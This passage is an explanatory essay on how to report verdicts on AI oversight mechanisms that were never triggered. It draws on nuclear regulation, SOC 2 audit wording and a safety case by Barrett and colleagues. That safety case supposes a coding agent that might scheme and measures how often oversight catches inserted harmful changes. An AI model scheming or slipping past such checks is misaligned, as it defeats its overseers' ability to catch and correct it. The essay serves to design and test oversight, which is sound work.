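The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a better argument when it dropped two safety requirements. A reactor that loses its coolant can release hydrogen into the containment, the strong sealed structure around the reactor, and enough hydrogen could burn and damage that structure. Plants therefore had to have recombiners, which turn hydrogen and oxygen into water, and purge systems, which remove the gas. The NRC's *Combustible Gas Control in Containment* (2003) ended both requirements and relaxed those for monitoring hydrogen and oxygen.

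NRC justified its decision with 20 years of research it had sponsored on how such gases form and behave in an accident, not with the fact that the recombiners had sat idle. The studies showed that the hydrogen from a "design-basis" loss of coolant, the standard accident a plant must be designed to withstand, would not cause the containment to fail early. NRC added that plants would still have enough other equipment to deal with longer-term threats to the containment.

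The event could still happen, but the regulator had studied what would follow without the recombiners and had considered what other protection remained. In the payment example, this is like showing what a successful fraud would cost and then checking the bank. No number of years without an accident could have provided that evidence. The engineers behind Ariane 5's guidance software had argued that the event in their case couldn't occur, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this against the new rocket's flight path.

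The NRC also made the change carefully. It called its approach "risk-informed", meaning that requirements should match the significance of the risk. Its staff gave separate results for monitors and recombiners, and for different types of containment, so a strong case for dropping one requirement couldn't hide a weak case for dropping another. The public could comment on the proposal, and an advisory committee chaired by Bonaca recommended approval. Plants with these requirements in their licences could then apply to the NRC to have them removed (NRC, 2003).

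The studies could have been wrong, and conditions can change. NRC's *Combustible gas control for nuclear power reactors* (2011) shows that existing reactors still had to meet other requirements for controlling these gases. After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, NRC reviewed hydrogen control in power reactors in detail and re-examined the earlier studies, including those behind the 2003 rule, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2020). If Team A abolishes its reviewer, it could also provide for a review by deciding in advance what would prompt one, such as a fraudulent request at a similar company or a change to the bank's name check.

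## Reporting the result in an audit or a safety case

The manager who decides whether team A keeps its reviewer will probably read a page or two about the evaluation and none of the payment logs. The evaluator has to write those pages so that nobody takes a quiet year as evidence that the reviewer works. Auditors have wording for controls that nobody needed during the period, and safety engineers set out arguments so that readers can see what they depend on. Both practices are useful, but an ordinary audit would probably still give team A's reviewer a clean result.

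### Design and operation

A company that lets another firm host its data can ask that firm for a SOC 2 report. In the report, an independent auditor gives an opinion on the firm's controls over security and related matters, following standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

Auditors separate a control's design from its operation. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit*, a control has a suitable design if it will achieve its purpose when people operate it as intended. Operating effectiveness concerns what happened when people operated it. A type 1 report covers only the design, as of a single date. A type 2 report covers both design and operation over a period, often a year, and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

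The international standard ISAE 3402, for controls that affect customers' financial reporting, makes the same distinction. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' 2010 text of the standard, *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization*, defines a test of controls as a procedure for evaluating how effectively the controls achieve their objectives, and relates those objectives to the risks that the controls should reduce. The standard doesn't cover engagements in which the auditor reports only on whether controls operated as described, which is sensible because controls can operate as described and still fail to achieve their objectives.

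METR, a nonprofit that develops ways to assess catastrophic risks from AI systems, has a type 1 report on the platform where it runs its evaluations. In METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), the auditor concludes that the platform's security controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025 and would give reasonable assurance "if its controls operated effectively as of that date" and if Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform, applied certain controls of its own. The opinion assumes that the controls operated effectively, which a type 2 examination would test, so it is not evidence that they work. It also covers only the platform's security, not the quality of METR's evaluations.

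In a type 1 report on team A's reviewer, the evaluator could confirm that the screen shows the old account next to the new one and that a rejection blocks the change. The evaluator could write this report without waiting for a fraud, but would have to say that it covers only the design.

### When a control never had to operate

The AICPA's guide for SOC 2 auditors covers controls that did not need to operate during the period under one heading and deviations under the next, according to the contents list given by the bookseller World of Books. Under deviations, the guide tells auditors to accumulate the instances in which controls did not operate effectively, as quoted by the compliance database Unified Compliance. This separation suggests that auditors shouldn't count an unneeded control as a failure.

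The *SOC 2 Type II Report* (2025) for minware, a company that analyses the productivity of software teams, provides an example of the wording. It assesses the company's controls against a numbered list of criteria for the year to 30 September 2025. Criterion CC6.5 concerns removing data from equipment before the company stops protecting it. According to the company's management, the controls for this criterion did not operate that year because "the circumstances that warranted the operation of those controls did not occur". The auditor, CBIZ CPAs, repeats this reason in a separate paragraph and adds that it therefore did not test the controls.

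This is clear and close to "not exercised", but it appears in a separate "emphasis of matter" paragraph, which draws attention to something without changing the opinion. In the opinion that follows, the auditor concludes that the controls in the company's description operated effectively throughout the period, and makes no exception for CC6.5. That is true of the CC6.5 controls only in the sense that team A's reviewer rejected every fraudulent request in a year that had none. A customer who skips to the opinion will assume that these controls worked. It would be safer to put the exception in the same sentence: "The controls operated effectively, except those for CC6.5, which we did not test because nothing required them to operate."

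The auditor of a British hosting company used nearly the same opinion for a very different result. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025) includes a control under which staff must acknowledge the employee handbook and code of conduct every year. The auditor tested it in three ways:

- Asking the Head of Compliance about the requirement produced no exceptions.
- Reading the handbook produced none either.
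- Checking the signed acknowledgements of 25 current employees showed that none of the 25 had made one.

The first two tests could show only that the requirement existed. At least 89% of the staff had probably not complied, according to the earlier formula for a run of successes, applied here to a run of failures. The auditor still concluded that ANS's controls operated effectively "in all material respects", presumably because a missing handbook signature doesn't endanger customers' data.

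So an opinion of "operated effectively" can cover a control that failed in every case sampled, as at ANS Group, or controls that no event required, as at minware. An evaluator of AI oversight should give each mechanism its own verdict, because an overall verdict on "human oversight" could combine an approval step that worked hundreds of times with a shutdown authority that nobody has used.

### How an audit would treat team A's reviewer

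An auditor probably wouldn't mark team A's reviewer as a control that did not operate, because the reviewer completed 60 reviews in the quiet year. The ANS Group auditor lists four methods of testing a control. The last column shows what each method would probably produce at team A.

| Method | What the auditor does | Likely result at team A |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks staff about the control | The reviewer describes checking each change |
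| Observation | Watches staff apply it | The reviewer checks a change carefully while the auditor watches |
| Inspection | Reads records and settings | The log shows 60 approvals, each given before the change took effect |
| Re-performance | Carries out the control independently | The auditor contacts the suppliers and also approves all 60 changes |

The auditor would write "no exceptions noted" in every row. A reviewer who normally approves requests without reading them could get the same four results if they behaved better while someone was watching. The audit would fairly test the gate, the rule that no change takes effect before review, but not whether the reviewer recognises a forgery.

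How strong the 60 approvals are as evidence depends on how team A words the control's objective. They are good evidence that someone reviews every change, but almost no evidence that fraudulent changes never take effect. If the objective is the second, the auditor can report that the review took place but that no request called for a rejection. Team A should choose the second objective, because the reviewer is there to reduce the risk of fraud.

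### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An audit opinion gives a conclusion about a list of controls. A safety case also sets out the reasoning. It divides a claim about the system into smaller and smaller claims until evidence can support each one. It also records defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this method called Assurance 2.0.

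For team A, part of a safety case might look like this.

| Part | After the quiet year | After the year with 40 inserted forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The reviewer stops at least 80% of fraudulent requests | The same |
| Evidence | 60 correct approvals and no losses | 34 of 40 forgeries stopped |
| Main defeater | Nobody sent a fraudulent request | The tests made fraud seem common, so the reviewer may do worse in a quiet year |
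| Effect | Leaves no evidence for the claim | Weakens the evidence |

The defeater in the first column shows why the evidence is not enough to accept the claim, which someone who read only the claim and evidence might miss. The person making the case has to either answer the defeater or leave it visible. In the second column, the claim is unproven even without the defeater, because the 95% interval for the hit rate runs from 71% to 93%.

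Barrett and colleagues also look for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but true enough for the decision. Treating the 40 forgeries as independent could be one if the evaluator wrote them separately, but if they all came from one template, the simplification is not true enough and becomes another defeater.

### An assumption that no measurement could test

The main example in Barrett and colleagues is RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. It wants an AI agent to write code for its products. The safety case's top claim is that three months of using the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the lifetime of the products. Unacceptable harm includes any death or a loss of more than $10 million.

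Barrett and colleagues assign half of this allowance to human malice, a quarter to honest mistakes by the agent, and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. The scheming allowance has to cover both harmful product code and damage to RobotCorp's own systems, but the claim for product code already uses all of it. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to divide it between the two.

RobotCorp took part of its argument from an earlier safety case by Google DeepMind. That case assumed that a company's existing oversight would work as well against an AI system as it does against human employees. The assumption may be true, but Barrett and colleagues withdrew it because it didn't specify how much the oversight would catch and "no measurement bears on it". They kept the old text in the case, marked as withdrawn, so that readers can see what changed.

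They replace it with a claim that RobotCorp's checks will catch at least a proportion *E* of harmful changes before they enter the product. They specify what the imagined adversary can do, require a false-alarm rate that the developers can tolerate, and plan to measure *E* by inserting harmful changes on purpose. Test results can contradict the new claim. If RobotCorp sets *E* at 99% and the checks miss 10 of 100 inserted changes, the result clearly counts against the claim.

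Barrett and colleagues give no value for *E*, and they mark the evidence as still to be gathered. If RobotCorp chose 99%, its oversight would have to catch 299 inserted changes without a miss to support that figure at 95% confidence. Even then, the test would cover only inserted changes, and a real agent might behave differently from the imagined adversary. The blank entries are reasonable because the fictional decision is whether to pay for more safety work, and the case doesn't argue that the agent is ready to deploy.

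The new claim also changed how Barrett and colleagues treated ten defeaters to the oversight argument. They cancelled the four that attacked the idea that a human reviewer can outdo the agent, because the case no longer includes that claim. Cancelling all four seems too quick. One is that reviewers can't read everything the agent writes with equal attention. This could still lower *E*, so it belongs in the case as something to test. Barrett and colleagues partly do this by planning to record whether reviewers catch fewer faults as they work through more changes.

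Three other defeaters concern timing. RobotCorp plans to suspend the agent and withdraw its code if it detects scheming, but by then some code may already have entered a build or reached a customer. The planned evidence is a drill in which staff would trigger a real alarm, time the suspension and check whether they had found all of the agent's code. A fast suspension wouldn't undo harm from products already in use, so Barrett and colleagues record that risk separately and rely partly on physical limits in the robots.

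The detection claim also applies only to a particular model version, surrounding software and set of permissions. If RobotCorp changes any of these, the agent can propose code but can't add it to the product until the checks have passed again. A verdict on any oversight mechanism needs a similar rule, because otherwise readers may keep citing the verdict after the mechanism or the agent has changed.

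### Wording for four verdicts

Before looking at the results, the evaluator needs to know the activation condition and the highest miss rate the company will accept. The verdict then depends on which events occurred and how the mechanism responded.

| Verdict | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Effective | Real events required the mechanism, and the upper limit on its miss rate is within the accepted maximum |
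| Ineffective | The mechanism missed so many real or inserted events that its miss rate is almost certainly above the maximum |
| Not exercised | No event of either kind required the mechanism |
| Exercised only by inserted events | Test events required it, real events did not, and the misses were too few to call it ineffective |

The table treats success and failure differently because a mechanism that fails realistic tests has a problem even if no one has attacked it yet, while one that passes might still fail against a real attacker. Readers should therefore know when evidence of success comes from tests.

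Team A's reviewer gets "not exercised" for the quiet year:

> **Not exercised.** From 1 January to 31 December, team A received no fraudulent requests (requests to change a supplier's bank details that did not come from the supplier). The agent made 20,000 payments, and the suppliers confirmed all 60 changes that the reviewer approved. We cannot put an upper limit on how often the reviewer would miss a fraudulent request. At 95% confidence, such requests arrive at most three times a year on average. This finding expires in 12 months. Team A should test the reviewer before then, and also if it changes the reviewer, the review screen, the agent or the payment software.

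A verdict of "not exercised" has an expiry date even though it gives the reviewer no credit. The date is meant to stop the verdict from becoming permanent as each year's evaluator copies the previous entry.

For the next year, suppose that team A accepts a miss rate of at most 20% and again receives no real fraudulent request:

> **Exercised only by inserted events.** Team A received no real fraudulent request in a year of 20,000 payments. We inserted 40, under the same condition as last year. The reviewer stopped 34 and approved six, a miss rate of 15% with a 95% interval of 7% to 29%. Because the interval includes the 20% maximum, we cannot tell whether the reviewer meets it. Forgeries were far more common in the test than in normal work, so the reviewer may miss more when they are rare. This finding expires in 12 months, or earlier if team A changes the reviewer, the review screen, the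 agent or the payment software, or learns of a new kind of fraud. Any of these changes requires a new test.

At the same miss rate, team A would need about 250 forgeries to bring the upper end of that interval below 20%. It may prefer to leave the matter unsettled, or to improve the review and test again.

If the reviewer had approved all 40 forgeries, the verdict would be different:

> We rate the review **ineffective**. In a year of 20,000 payments, we inserted 40 requests to change bank details that the suppliers had not made. The reviewer approved all 40. At 95% confidence, the reviewer misses at least 93% of such requests, and team A accepts a miss rate of at most 20%. This finding stands until team A changes the review and a new test shows an improvement, even if the change is to retrain the reviewer.

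A result of "ineffective" has no expiry date because a fault doesn't go away with time. If the result lapsed after a year, a company could get rid of it by waiting.

Team A's gate did have real opportunities in the quiet year. Suppose that the company accepts a failure rate of at most 5% for it:

> We rate the gate **effective**. It must hold every change to a supplier's bank details until the change has been reviewed. In a year of 20,000 payments, staff and suppliers requested 60 changes, and the gate held all 60 until the reviewer had approved them. At 95% confidence, it fails for at most 4.9% of ordinary requests. Nobody tried to get around it, so we make no finding about deliberate attempts. This finding expires in 12 months, or earlier if team A changes the payment software or who can edit supplier records. Either change requires a new test.

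The sentence about deliberate attempts matters because a mechanism can be effective under one activation condition and not exercised under another. Without that sentence, a reader could take the gate's 60 ordinary successes as evidence that an agent or an employee couldn't bypass the gate.

Sometimes real events do require a mechanism, but there are too few of them to call it either "effective" or "ineffective". The evaluator should then report the count and the upper limit on the miss rate without choosing a verdict. In the later year of the earlier example, the reviewer held three forged requests and approved one. The upper limit on the miss rate was 75%, but one miss in four doesn't prove that the rate is above 20%. If the evaluator also inserted test events, the evaluator should report their count separately from the count of real events.

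None of the four verdicts fits team B, which has no reviewer to judge. Its evaluator could write:

> Team B has no mechanism for reviewing changes to suppliers' bank details. Its agent made 20,000 payments in the year, and no fraudulent change request arrived. At 95% confidence, such requests arrive at most three times a year on average. We have no evidence of what one would do at team B. Team B has no reviewer because [reason], and [name] accepted the risk. [Name] should reconsider the decision in 12 months, or earlier if the agent, the payment software or the bank's checks change.

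The blank is the most important part. If team B can fill it only with "no losses so far", the team hasn't given a reason. A cap on payments to new accounts would be a reason if the evaluator had tested it. Team B also has no review log to compare with its records, so the evaluator has to establish the count of zero from the payment software's change history and the suppliers' answers.

### Who reads the verdict

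Internal auditors are likely readers. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants says they evaluate and improve a company's governance, risk management and internal control. They will want to repeat the evaluator's count, so the file behind each verdict should include the dated activation condition, the search results and the list of inserted events. They should also check who produced the evidence. Barrett and colleagues give no weight to what RobotCorp's agent wrote unless someone independently establishes the same facts. By that rule, if team A's agent compiled the list of 60 changes, an auditor should get the list directly from the payment software.

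Minware's auditor restricts use of its report to customers, business partners, regulators and others who know enough about internal control and its limitations. A verdict on AI oversight can easily reach people without that knowledge, such as a board member who sees one line on a slide, so the words "only by inserted events" belong in the verdict itself, not in a note beneath it.

Even a careful reader may misunderstand the result, so Barrett and colleagues suggest testing the decision-maker, although they haven't yet tried the tests. In one, an expert changes a fact, such as how well the oversight performs, and the decision-maker predicts how the safety case changes. In another, someone plants an error in the case and asks the decision-maker to find it. Team A could run the second test with little effort by giving the manager a draft that rates the oversight "effective" for the quiet year,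 with the count of zero still printed below. If the manager signs the draft, team A learns that the manager would miss this kind of error.
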